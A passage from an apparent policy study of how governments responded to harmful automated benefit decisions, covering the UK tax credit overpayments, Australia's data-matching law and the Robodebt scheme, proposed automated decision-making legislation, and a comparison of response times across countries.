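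In August the minister refused the general write-off. Public Finance's *Minister refuses to write off tax credit overpayments* (2005) reports that she argued the existing test of reasonable belief was fair to both claimants and taxpayers. According to Community Care, she agreed to tell people that they could challenge recovery and said the government would consider a statutory test. In October HMRC's chairman, David Varney, told MPs that Abraham had only asked the department to "consider" that test. The department was doing so but had no plans to adopt it (Public Finance's *R&C wants to claw back all overpayments* (2005)).

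Primarolo's argument was reasonable for obvious mistakes, since a family whose payments suddenly double can be expected to ask why, and other taxpayers would have to cover the cost if it kept the money. But the test is fair only if people can see the mistake. In one case HMRC refused to write off a woman's debt, saying her notices would have shown that it had wrongly classed her as disabled. Abraham's staff read the notices and found that none said she was classed as disabled.

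While ministers were refusing a general write-off, HMRC was cancelling far more debts than before. From April 2005 it used a quicker procedure to clear a backlog of disputes, deciding many of them by the size of the debt and the number of times it had revised the award. Write-offs after a dispute rose from 10,300 in 2004–05 to 160,702 in 2005–06. This helped many people whom a general write-off would have covered, but only those who had disputed their debts.

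HMRC then went back to examining what each claimant should have noticed. In 2006–07, 371,282 households disputed recovery and HMRC wrote off 9,912 overpayments, less than 3% of the number of disputes, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Eighth Report* of February 2008. The Ombudsman put that year's write-offs for official error at about £9 million, while the committee put them at £61 million. The lower figure is roughly £900 for each successful dispute, so the higher one probably includes debts that nobody had disputed.

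### The follow-up report of October 2007

The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Tax Credits* (2007) sets out what happened to each of the 12 recommendations. HMRC had carried out most of them by then, although the headlines of August 2005 had suggested a broad rejection. It had mainly accepted those that improved its service, and refused or weakened those that would have cancelled debts or given people new rights.

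| Recommendation of June 2005 | Position in October 2007 |
|---|---|
| Tell people on the notice that they can dispute recovery | Done |
| Limit deductions during the year | Done by hand from January 2007 and automatically from June |
| Decide whether a debt is recoverable before taking money | Only partly done: HMRC suspends recovery if the claimant disputes it |
| Write off debts caused by official error in the first two years | Refused |
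| Adopt the social security test, with appeals to a tribunal | Not adopted: HMRC planned to pilot a faster review by the Adjudicator |

The Adjudicator reviewed complaints under a contract with HMRC, and Abraham did not see how this could replace an independent tribunal.

The government had accepted in principle that people should have a period of notice before any recovery began. But in June 2007 it told MPs that HMRC could not make the necessary change to the computer system in the short or medium term. HMRC therefore continued a practice that Abraham had called maladministration two years earlier. She repeated the criticism but could do nothing more to enforce it.

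The service had improved. HMRC measured the accuracy of its processing at 97.7% in 2005–06, up from 78.6% in the first year, and Abraham found the new award notices much clearer. She also saw fewer cases of people receiving a string of contradictory notices, although *Tax credits*, a response from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), mentions a claimant who had just received three in one day. System faults still affected about 38,000 cases. One attempted repair, a software update in October 2006, wrongly stopped payments in some 12,500 cases, and HMRC did not correct this until the following April.

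Abraham's main new criticism was of how officials applied the test of reasonable belief. One claimant, Ms G, noticed in April 2003 that her award was based on the wrong income and told HMRC, which did nothing. It later demanded £1,450 from her, saying she should have expected a corrected notice and followed the matter up. If she had not reported the error, HMRC could have said that she should have spotted it. Abraham compared this to Catch-22.

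HMRC and the Adjudicator replied that officials were following the guidance correctly and that the guidance itself caused the harsh results. Abraham thought the guidance allowed fairer decisions. The disagreement mattered little to claimants, and HMRC was already consulting on a replacement. Under the new test, if someone reported a mistake and HMRC failed to act within 30 days, it would have to cancel any overpayment that arose after that. An early version of the code had contained a similar rule, but HMRC removed it.

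### How much the Ombudsman achieved

Abraham published her first report 26 months after the launch. She had described the problems in her annual report of July 2004 and might have published sooner, but HMRC had assured her that they were teething troubles, and she decided to give it time. No claimant had to find a lawyer or wait for a test case, but the computer kept making deductions in the meantime.

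The Ombudsman's office was good at working out what had happened to a particular family. It could have the department assemble the notices, the computer's record of transactions, the letters and the recorded telephone calls, which claimants could not do themselves. One woman, Mrs J, insisted that an official had told her by telephone that she would not have to repay £2,298. Neither HMRC nor the Adjudicator had listened to the call. When they listened to it at the Ombudsman's request, they found that she was right, and HMRC cancelled the debt and paid her £100.

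By comparing such cases, Abraham could also show how parts of the system worked against each other. For example, emergency cheques led to duplicate payments and then to deductions.

But few people could get this help. Abraham reported on 393 tax credit cases in 2006–07, about one for every thousand households that disputed recovery that year. From April 2006 she normally accepted only complaints that had been through both stages of HMRC's complaints process and then the Adjudicator. She still upheld 74% of the cases at least in part. HMRC's chairman, Paul Gray, told MPs he would not be satisfied until the figure was around 20 to 30% (Public Administration Committee, *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007). HMRC could have used her findings to correct similar decisions, but the Public Accounts Committee found that it did not analyse how its decisions changed after she intervened.

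Abraham did not investigate who was to blame for the computer system's failures. The Public Accounts Committee looked into this further and found that the system still had 199 known software errors in October 2005. The following month, HMRC settled its claim against the supplier, EDS, for £71.25 million, but £26.5 million of that depended on EDS winning new government work. HMRC had received very little of that portion by early 2008, according to the committee. The government therefore had a financial reason to give more business to the company it blamed for the failure.

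### Which changes came from the reports

The clearest results of the 2005 report were the information on how to dispute a debt, which Primarolo accepted in her reply, and the limits on deductions during the year. The Treasury announced the limits that December, six months after Abraham recommended them. Abraham also deserves some credit for the suspension of disputed recoveries, although Drabble's legal opinion had already put pressure on HMRC.

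Some improvements were under way before Abraham published her report. The National Audit Office (2005) records that Primarolo announced plans in May to improve the system. The quicker procedure for disputes, which led to the 160,000 write-offs, had started in April. Abraham's staff were already questioning HMRC that spring, so her investigation may have influenced both changes, but her report does not show that it caused either.

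Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with benefits and debts, published its own critical report on the same day as Abraham's, according to The Independent. In early 2006, a committee of MPs criticised the scheme's heavy reliance on its computer system (The Register's *MPs hit out at Tax Credit Scheme* (2006)). That April, another committee called the system's operation "deplorable" (Public Finance's *Tax credit reforms will cut errors* (2006)). The committees could question HMRC's chairman in public, which probably made it harder for the department to ignore Abraham's findings.

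A budget decision did most to reduce overpayments. In December 2005 the Treasury raised the amount of extra income that HMRC would ignore from £2,500 to £25,000, starting in April 2006. Under the new limit, the mother in the earlier example could have kept the £740. HMRC estimated that the higher limit would cost about £500 million a year in extra entitlements. Abraham had not recommended this change. She had asked whether such an uncertain system could suit poor families, but she regarded its design as a matter for government and Parliament.

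The whole December 2005 package was meant to cut overpayments by a third. Officials designing the scheme had expected to overpay about 750,000 families a year, but the actual number had been about 1.9 million. According to a later House of Commons committee report, it fell to 1.3 million in 2006–07, which is close to the intended reduction. Later governments lowered the threshold in stages, and by April 2016 it was back at £2,500.

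### The debts that moved to Universal Credit

The higher threshold did not cancel old debts. HMRC had overpaid £6 billion in the first three years. By March 2007 it had collected £2 billion and written off £0.7 billion, and it did not expect to recover £1.6 billion of the remaining £3.3 billion.

Universal Credit replaced tax credits in stages from 2013, and the last tax credit awards ended in April 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates Universal Credit monthly, largely from wages that employers report, so a pay rise normally reduces the next payment instead of creating a debt for the whole year. But when families moved to Universal Credit, HMRC passed their unpaid tax credit debts to the DWP, which could deduct them from the monthly payments.

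Parliament also abandoned the social security rule that Abraham had wanted HMRC to adopt. Under the Welfare Reform Act 2012, the department may recover an overpayment of Universal Credit even if its own officials caused it.

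## Australia: the 1990 data-matching law, official guidance and Robodebt

Most Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, unlike British tax credits, which depended on a family's income over a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's benefit agency nevertheless used yearly tax figures to recalculate benefits it had already paid, and demanded money from several hundred thousand people.

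By the time Robodebt began, Australia had a detailed statute on data matching, official guidance on automated decisions, a tribunal that could decide benefit cases afresh, and an ombudsman who could investigate without waiting for a complaint. The scheme is therefore a good test of how such safeguards work when an agency wants to avoid them.

### The matching cycle of the 1990 Act

In 1987 the Australian government dropped a plan for a national identity card after public protests. Instead it expanded the use of the tax file number, which the tax office gives each taxpayer, and assured the public that the number was for tax. By 1990 it wanted to use the same number to check benefit claims.

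Parliament agreed, with strict conditions. Parliament of Australia's *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990* (1991), in force from 23 January 1991, allowed a single matching program. Officers in the Department of Social Security, whom the Act calls the matching agency, ran it in repeated cycles of six steps:

1. Four departments that paid benefits gave the matching agency their claimants' identity details, incomes and tax file numbers. The matching agency tested whether the numbers were valid and checked doubtful ones against electoral and health insurance records.
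2. It sent the numbers to the tax office.
3. The tax office returned the identity details and declared income it held for each person.
4. The matching agency compared the two sets of identity details. If it could not resolve a discrepancy, it told the office that had supplied the data.
5. It looked for people who might be drawing benefits they were not entitled to, and for incomes that disagreed. It left out the tax income of anyone whose identity was still in doubt.
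6. It sent the results to the departments and the tax office, but did not return tax file numbers to the departments.

The rule on doubtful identities dealt with mismatched records at an early stage, whereas American agencies often left them to a later manual check.

Parliament also set time limits.

| Stage | Limit in the original Act |
|---|---|
| Number of cycles | Nine a year, one at a time |
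| Whole cycle | Two months |
| Comparing payments and incomes (step 5) | 24 hours |
| Sending out the results (step 6) | Seven days |
| Deciding to act on a result or investigate it | 90 days, after which the agency had to destroy the information |
| Starting action | 12 months, unless the head of the agency granted up to 12 more |

The 90-day limit prevented agencies from keeping old suspicions on file for later use. The Act also prohibited online transfers, so agencies had to send the data on tape or disk.

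The matching provisions were due to expire after two years. The *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Amendment Act 1992* extended them to January 1994 and gave the matching agency seven days instead of 24 hours for step 5. It also let a department test a sample of results and suggest a correction to the matching algorithm before the agency sent out the rest.

### Notice, checking and the Privacy Commissioner

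Before cutting someone's benefit or recovering an overpayment because of a match, a department had to write to that person. The letter had to set out the information and the proposed action, and allow 21 days for a written objection. A department could skip the letter if sending it would prejudice a criminal investigation. From 1992 it could also correct its own administrative errors without waiting, but still had to tell the person.

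Departments also needed reasonable procedures for confirming a match before they relied on it, unless they had good grounds to think it was right. In judging this, they had to consider whether the two sets of data were consistent "in content and context". But a department could confirm a match by asking the person concerned, without checking the original records, as long as it said so. The American Act of 1988 was stricter on this point because it required officials to verify the match.

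Supervision was stronger than in the United States, where boards of an agency's own officials approved its matches. The Australian Privacy Commissioner was independent of the departments and issued guidelines that bound them. The matching agency had to file a public document with the Commissioner explaining why it had rejected alternatives to matching, what the program would cost and save, and what the letters to claimants would look like. The Commissioner could demand changes to the technical standards, investigate breaches and recommend compensation, but could not cancel the program. If a department failed to act on a critical report within 60 days, the Commissioner had to write a second one, which the minister had to put before Parliament.

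### Section 6A, Report 46 and the 2007 guide

The 1990 Act regulated how departments found discrepancies, while the benefit laws determined what people were owed. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make any decision the head could make under social security law, and treats the result as the head's own decision. Like the British deeming provision of 1998, it makes no exception for discretion. The section is binding law, but it gives the department a power and does not require it to test the program or explain its results.

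The Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, supplied some of the missing standards in November 2004. Its Report 46, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*, sets out 27 principles for "expert systems", programs that apply legal rules to facts. The Council thought a computer should make a decision on its own only if the decision involved no discretion and legislation authorised the computer to make it. It also thought a program that helped an official exercise discretion should not steer the official towards a particular outcome. The Council wanted systems to apply the law correctly and record how they had reached each decision.

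In February 2007 a working group of federal agencies turned this advice into a *Better Practice Guide*, with checklists for people planning, building and running such systems.

Neither document was legally binding, so an agency could ignore them without breaking the law, and a claimant could not challenge a decision merely because it departed from them. Auditors and ombudsmen could use them as a standard, but only once someone examined the system. The government stopped funding the Council in 2015, the year the Robodebt pilots began, and did not re-establish it until 2024. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a recent consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, lists the Council's Report 46 among its sources.

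### How agencies moved outside the 1990 Act

The 1990 safeguards applied to only one program, so agencies could avoid them by matching data under other laws, and most did. The Australian Information Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2021), which accompanied new privacy rules under the Act, records that only the Department of Veterans' Affairs was still using the Act. Services Australia, which now pays most benefits, relied on other legislation, as did the tax office and the education department. That legislation allowed them to use even tax file numbers for matching.

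The Commissioner issued the new rules mainly to keep the existing protections from lapsing. If an agency confirms a match only by asking the person, the rules require it to explain how it examined the discrepancy and to allow at least 28 days for a reply. Such an explanation might have helped people who received Robodebt notices, but the rules cover only matching under the 1990 Act.

The Australian Parliament has kept the Act but loosened it over the years, removing the expiry clause and allowing agencies to send data online. The most recent change, on 1 July 2026, was minor. The *Veterans' Entitlements, Treatment and Support (Simplification and Harmonisation) Act 2025* made the definition of the Veterans' Affairs Department refer to a different statute, but left the matching steps and the duty to give notice unchanged.

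The Department of Human Services, which then ran the benefit system, conducted the Robodebt matches outside the 1990 Act, under voluntary guidelines. The Robodebt Royal Commission later doubted whether the exchanges of tax data were lawful, according to Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. It recommended that the government get legal advice on the exchanges still running. The government agreed, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports.

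### Income averaging

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies by hand, and could ask the claimant or the employer about them. They left a much larger number unreviewed.

In late 2014 and early 2015, officials proposed to work through discrepancies going back to the 2010–11 tax year. The federal anti-corruption commission (NACC, 2026) calls this proposal the "PAYG Clean Up", after the pay-as-you-go system under which employers deduct tax from wages. The NACC investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

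The department ran pilots in 2015 and introduced an online system nationally in September 2016. If a former claimant did not supply other figures, the program took the yearly wage an employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly over the period of employment, and treated the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year and receives the full benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. In this simplified version of the benefit rules, the first $100 of fortnightly earnings does not affect the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

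She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to 13 × $500 = $6,500, which is exactly what she received. But her employer's report shows $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. The program calculates:

- average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- reduction in benefit: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight
- supposed entitlement: 13 × ($500 − $450) = $650
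- supposed debt: $6,500 − $650 = $5,850

The department often added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring her bill to $6,435. She had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. If another claimant earns $400 one fortnight and $800 the next, the correct benefits are $350 and $150, a total of $500. Using the average of $600, the program would allow $250 for each fortnight, which gives the same total. If the claimant earns nothing and then $200, averaging gives $50 too much, because the average doesn't show that earnings exceeded $100 in one fortnight. The large false debts arose mainly for people who had worked for only part of the year, or who had earned too much in some fortnights to receive any benefit. These patterns are common among students, casual workers and people who have just found a job.

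A discrepancy between yearly figures was therefore a sensible reason to look at a file, but it did not prove a debt. The 1990 guidelines would have required a department to consider whether the data were consistent in content and context, and yearly and fortnightly incomes are not. The 90-day limit would also have stopped the department from keeping a backlog of unexamined matches, although it could have matched the same tax years again.

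The 1990 Act might not have stopped the scheme altogether. A department could still have confirmed the discrepancies by writing to people, and the first Robodebt letters gave them 21 days to respond, as the Act did. But the Privacy Commissioner would at least have received the draft letters and technical standards in advance, and could have asked why averaging was being used.

### Who had to prove the fortnightly income

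In a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission identified five departures from earlier practice. The most important was that the department now treated the tax data as its main evidence of income, and could demand money on that basis even if neither the employer nor the former claimant had confirmed the figures. Previously, compliance officers had examined the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers.

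Under Robodebt, former claimants had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs held more than five years earlier. Some never saw the first letter because the department sent it to an old address. If people did not reply, the program charged them a debt based on their average income. The department could take the money from their current benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors after them.

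The department had reason to ask claimants, since they had a duty to report their earnings and usually knew more about their past jobs than an official did. Asking them also cost far less than contacting an employer about each discrepancy. This justified sending a letter but not treating silence as proof, especially when the department could require employers to provide records and former claimants could not.

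The law also put the burden on the department. A person owes a social security debt only if the department paid them more than they were entitled to, and entitlement depends on fortnightly income. The department therefore needed evidence of income in the fortnights in question. Section 6A, like other deeming provisions, could not make up for missing evidence. The decision would also have been unlawful if an official had done the same division on paper.

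Report 46 would have done little to stop Robodebt, for a similar reason. The scheme involved only arithmetic, with no discretion in the Council's sense, and section 6A supplied the legislative authority. It failed the requirement to apply the law correctly, but only the department checked that before the launch.

### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

The government's own legal advice was the first safeguard to fail. In December 2014, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit laws, advised that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no new law was needed. Ministers therefore approved the scheme without asking Parliament to change how benefits were calculated, so Parliament had no bill to examine.

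The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, found the flaw early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged income could not establish a debt and that the former claimant did not have to disprove the debt. He and other members set aside more debts for similar reasons.

The department did not appeal. It corrected the individual cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It was entitled to do so because decisions at this level of the tribunal did not bind it in other cases. The tribunal also did not publish these decisions, so most recipients and their lawyers never learned that the argument had succeeded.

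If the department thought Carney was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions, and from there to the Federal Court on a point of law. By not appealing, it avoided the risk of a loss that would have affected every averaged debt. Carney set out the legal argument publicly in academic articles from 2018, but these had no legal effect on the debts.

In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that income averaging was unlawful, but the department did not have the advice finalised.

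### The Ombudsman's report of April 2017

Newspapers reported many false debts over the summer of 2016–17. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry and found serious problems with the service. The department had not explained clearly enough that it would average people's income if they did not give details, and its first letters did not include the telephone number of the team that could help. The Ombudsman recommended clearer letters, a better online system and more help for vulnerable people. The department accepted the recommendations and made many of the changes.

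But the Ombudsman did not say that averaging was unlawful, and described the debts as accurate on the information the department had when it raised them. The debt of the woman in the earlier example was accurate only in the sense that the program had done the division correctly. Ministers could then cite an independent report to defend the scheme.

The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during the inquiry. The British Ombudsman's method of working from a department's own records can fail if the department is not candid. The Australian office could also have examined the legality of averaging itself or consulted outside counsel, and it had good reason to because the issue was already in dispute.

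The report came early enough to have prevented most of the harm. The Australian Government later counted 681,292 reviews under a revised version of the program, which began in early 2017, and acknowledged that most people were targeted after it began. The revised version had better letters but still averaged the income of people who did not reply.

### The court concession and the settlements

Victoria Legal Aid brought two test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the department cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, which left little for the court to decide. The second concerned Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken towards a supposed debt of less than $3,000.

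In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on court cases, advised that averaged tax data alone could not support a debt. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop relying on such data alone. On 27 November it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared by consent that the department had lacked the evidence to conclude that she owed the money and that there had been no basis for the 10% fee.

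Judicial review thus did what the tribunal and the Ombudsman had not, but it took 38 months from the national launch. Masterton's case shows how a department can keep a court from ruling on a general question by dropping individual debts as people challenge them.

The government said in May 2020 that it would refund the money, and in November agreed to settle a class action for a further $112 million. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, members of the class action appealed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation.

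The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its report, with 57 recommendations, on 7 July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes used the commission's power to compel witnesses and documents to reconstruct what officials had known in 2014. But she was not appointed until August 2022, almost three years after averaging ended.

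### The promised law on automated decisions

Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 concerned automation in general. Holmes wanted the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and to consider a body to monitor those systems. The government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the 57 recommendations, including these two.

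It then consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, a summary the Attorney-General's Department published in August 2025. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. By September there was still no government bill.

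For now, the most specific advice comes from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that a computer needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. The provision granting that authority should specify the decisions it covers and name a responsible person, usually a minister or the head of an agency. Departments should consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for such a provision, and get its advice if the computer will exercise discretion or judgement. Like Report 46, the note is not binding, and it states that it is not official policy.

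From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to include key details of their automated decisions in their privacy policies, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) explains. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on how to apply this duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). In January 2026 the regulator reported that, of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed on their websites that they did so. A privacy policy describes a system in general terms, so it would not tell a particular person that a computer had averaged her wages.

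Meanwhile, the government has been introducing more automation in individual programs. In November 2025 it made a new tool compulsory for deciding how much support an older person receives at home. Human assessors enter the information, but at first they could not override the tool's classification, even if they thought it was plainly wrong. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Ombudsman opened an investigation, and the Senate passed a private bill to restore the assessors' judgement. The government then allowed changes to results that are "clearly incorrect", according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.

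A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would go further by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that includes exercising discretion. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that this would allow automation where people ordinarily rely on human judgement, and make the resulting decisions harder to review. When the government first responded to the Royal Commission, the minister Bill Shorten had said the disability scheme differed from Robodebt because a person remained involved and could change the result.

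Another government bill would support automated decisions in social security and clarify how officials may use tax data on income. A Senate committee backed it despite some concerns about the data, according to Andersen's *August 2026 monthly tax update* (2026). These bills would give agencies the express authority that the drafting guidance calls for, but the government is asking Parliament to grant it before the general safeguards exist.

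Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026 to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her complaint that "there are still no guardrails around the use of automation across government". Her bill would require agencies to assess the risks of their systems, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and let a person override high-risk ones. It would also generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, according to a summary by OPAX, a site that tracks parliamentary business.

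The ban on automating discretion would probably not have applied to Robodebt, which used a fixed formula. The duty to explain would have been more useful. If each letter had shown the yearly wage, the division by 26 and the resulting fortnightly income, many recipients could have seen at once that the department was counting wages from months when they were not claiming.

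## How long the responses took and which ones worked

The Australian government stopped averaging incomes 38 months after Robodebt's national launch, while nearly eleven years passed between Project Match and the American statute on data matching. These figures measure different things. The Australian interval ends when one practice stopped, and the American one when the president signed a general law. A fair comparison needs the same dates for every case:

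- **Deployment:** when an agency began using the system.
- **Harm or alarm:** the earliest documented injury or public protest.
- **Ruling or report:** the first decision by a court or tribunal, or the first official report, on the problem.
- **Binding rule:** a statute, final court ruling or government-wide policy that agencies had to follow for everyone in the same position.
- **Evidence:** the first good evidence of whether the rule worked or, where there was no rule, whether some other response did.

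| Case | Deployment | Harm or alarm | Ruling or report | Binding rule | Evidence | Years from deployment to rule | Years from harm or alarm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal programs making unreviewed decisions | Late 1950s | 1969 | Apr 1976 | Jul 1978 | 1982 | About 20 | About 9 |
| German computer-printed notices | 1950s | 1959 | Jul 1972 | May 1976 | 2016 | About 20 | About 17 |
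| US Social Security overpayments | Late 1950s | Jun 1972 | Feb 1974 | Jun 1979 | Jul 1981 | About 20 | 7 |
| US Medicare notices | Unclear | Mar 1977 | Mar 1979 | None by 1984 | Jul 1984 | – | – |
| US data matching | Nov 1977 | Nov 1977 | 1986 | Oct 1988 | 1990 | 11 | 11 |
| French personal files (SAFARI) | Mar 1970 | Mar 1974 | Sep 1975 | Jan 1978 | 1981 | 8 | 4 |
| British tax filing notices | Unclear | 2017 | 2017 | Jul 2020 | Jul 2024 | – | 3 |
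| British tax credits | Apr 2003 | Apr 2003 | Jun 2005 | None | Oct 2007 | – | – |
| Australian matching of tax and benefit files | 1991 | 1987 | None | Jan 1991 | 2021 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Robodebt | Sep 2016 | Summer 2016–17 | Mar 2017 | None by Dec 2026 | Nov 2019 | – | – |

Several entries are debatable. SAFARI never ran as planned, so the French row starts when the statistics institute's journal mentioned the project. The German row ends in 2016 because parliament had to add a separate rule for full automation that year. The entry for British tax credits shows no binding rule because the higher income threshold of 2006 changed what families were entitled to, not how HMRC had to treat them. The Federal Court's order of November 2019 decided only Deanna Amato's case, although the government had already announced that it would no longer rely on averaging alone for anyone.

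In the nine cases with a ruling or report, it came a median of about two years after the first harm or alarm. A binding rule took a median of seven years, but only seven cases produced one. If the other three are included as still without a rule when the record ends, that median rises to about ten years. With so few cases, choosing a different date for one of them could move any of these figures by a year or more.

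### Where to start counting

How long Congress took to regulate data matching depends on the starting point. It acted eleven years after Project Match, about six years after the Massachusetts bank match of 1982 produced the first clear evidence of wrong terminations, and a little over two years after the Office of Technology Assessment's 1986 report.

Deployment is often the hardest starting point to date, even though it looks like the most objective. *Computerisation and E-Government in Social Security* (Adler and Henman, 2005), a survey of experts in 13 countries, dates the first social security computers in the United States, Germany and Australia to the mid-1950s. GAO had dated the American ones to the late 1950s. Experts from the same country sometimes gave different dates, possibly because they had different systems in mind, and Adler and Henman used the earliest.

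Counting from deployment also includes years when there may have been nothing to respond to. Social Security had paid benefits by computer for more than a decade before it withheld Evelyn Elliott's cheque. Counting from the first known harm avoids this, but it makes a government's response look fast if the harm stayed hidden for long. HMRC's computers had been issuing filing notices for years before a tribunal questioned them in 2017, so the three years in the table measure only how fast Parliament acted once the government risked losing money.

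How long a response took also depends on whether one counts to the change in law or to the change in practice. The Supreme Court decided *Califano v. Yamasaki* seven years after Elliott lost her payment, but Social Security did not start scheduling hearings automatically until almost four years after that. The president signed the American matching law in October 1988, but many states were still ignoring parts of it in mid-1990, and Congress relaxed it that November.

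Computers may not be the main reason for these delays. *Administrative Justice and the Rule of Law*, a lecture by the Australian barrister Perry (2010), recounts a reform that had little to do with computers. In 1971 a committee chaired by the judge John Kerr proposed a new system of administrative law for Australia. The government appointed the first federal ombudsman in March 1977 and brought the new judicial review statute into force in October 1980, nine years after the committee reported. Both main parties supported the reforms, but public servants opposed them bitterly.

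Six cases in the table have both a ruling or report and a later binding rule. The gap between the two was shorter in these cases, roughly two to five and a half years. The comparison suggests that several years is a normal interval for administrative law. It does not show that governments deal with computers unusually fast, because Kerr's reforms were much broader than any of these rules.

The quickest responses were not the most useful to the people affected. The Australian Ombudsman reported on Robodebt within months but missed the scheme's central legal flaw. Britain's section 103 became law less than nine months after it was announced, but it protected the tax authority.

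### Whether agencies complied

A response can succeed in several ways: agencies obey it, errors fall, people get their money back, or the rule still applies when officials adopt a new technique. Few of the responses did well on more than one or two of these.

Agencies complied best with specific duties that an outsider could enforce, as with Social Security's hearings after *Yamasaki*. But a specific duty was not always enough. Many American states ignored the matching law's notice period until Congress changed it.

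The Data Integrity Boards met their formal requirements, but GAO found none that had refused a match. Guidance was no more effective. GAO found in 1982 that agencies were doing little to carry out OMB's 1978 policy, even though it was binding, and Australia's non-binding 2004 principles did not prevent Robodebt.

Ombudsmen's recommendations had more effect than their lack of legal force would suggest. HMRC carried out most of what Ann Abraham recommended in 2005, although a court or a statute could have forced it to make the changes it refused.

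Compliance can also be a misleading measure. The Australian department could follow the Ombudsman's 2017 recommendations and still average incomes, because none of them was to stop doing so. A deeming provision imposes no duty on an agency, so an agency can hardly breach one.

### Whether errors fell

The evidence on errors is much poorer. A good test of a rule would compare the error rate before and after it, measured the same way, and preferably also the rate in a similar program without the rule, but no case has these figures.

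British tax credits come closest to showing that procedural changes worked, because HMRC's processing became more accurate and it overpaid fewer families. But HMRC was repairing a badly launched computer system anyway, and overpayments fell after the income threshold rose in 2006. The best-documented improvement therefore came mainly from a more generous benefit rule, and procedural changes contributed little.

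Procedural rights may still prevent errors that nobody counts, since an official who has to defend a decision at a hearing could plausibly check the file more carefully beforehand. The number of decisions that Social Security reversed after its conferences cannot show whether this happened.

### Whether people got redress

Individual rights helped only the few people who used them, but a collective remedy can help the rest. After the Robodebt test cases and class action, the Australian government agreed to repay the money it had collected through income averaging, whether or not a person had ever objected.

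Redress that depends on an agency's goodwill can disappear quickly. HMRC wrote off many disputed tax credit debts while clearing a backlog but far fewer the following year, although claimants' legal rights had not changed.

Deeming provisions can reduce redress, as section 103 did for Peter Marano, although one might have helped Joseph Pintarich.

### Whether the rules survived new techniques

Rules lasted longest when they depended on what the government did to a person. The right to a hearing on waiving repayment applies when Social Security recovers an overpayment, whether the agency found it on punched cards or through a payroll company's data feed. The agency's instructions still listed the court-ordered terms in 2023. Germany's limit on automating discretionary decisions has also survived, because it refers to the type of decision.

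Officials could more easily avoid rules that depended on how they reached a decision. The French limit of 1978 applied to decisions based *solely* on a computer profile, so an office could avoid it by having a person approve the results. The American matching law covered benefits and federal payrolls but not voter rolls. Australia's law of 1990 governed a single matching program, and by 2021 only one department still used it.

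An independent regulator can respond to cases that the wording of a rule doesn't cover. In 1981 France's CNIL objected to a system that selected infants automatically, which the 1978 limit might not have covered. But it relied on its power to give an opinion before a system was launched, and Parliament weakened the effect of such opinions in 2004.

On this evidence, the self-policing boards did worst, since they added paperwork without stopping a single data match. Rights to notice and a hearing lasted, but they helped few people unless someone could bring a case for the whole group. Independent regulators did better than the boards, though most of the evidence so far comes from France and from an Australian law that agencies abandoned. New Zealand offers evidence over a longer period.

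### New Zealand's matching rules

New Zealand's Privacy Act 1993 required an independent Privacy Commissioner to supervise every authorised government data match. The rules came early, since Parliament had approved many of the programs only two years before, although one match using employers' staff lists had been running since 1987.

Each new match needed its own statutory authority. According to the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner's *Section 106 report on unused information matching provisions* (2018), the Commissioner examined a proposed provision and told the minister whether the public interest justified the intrusion. A parliamentary committee then took public submissions before Parliament voted.

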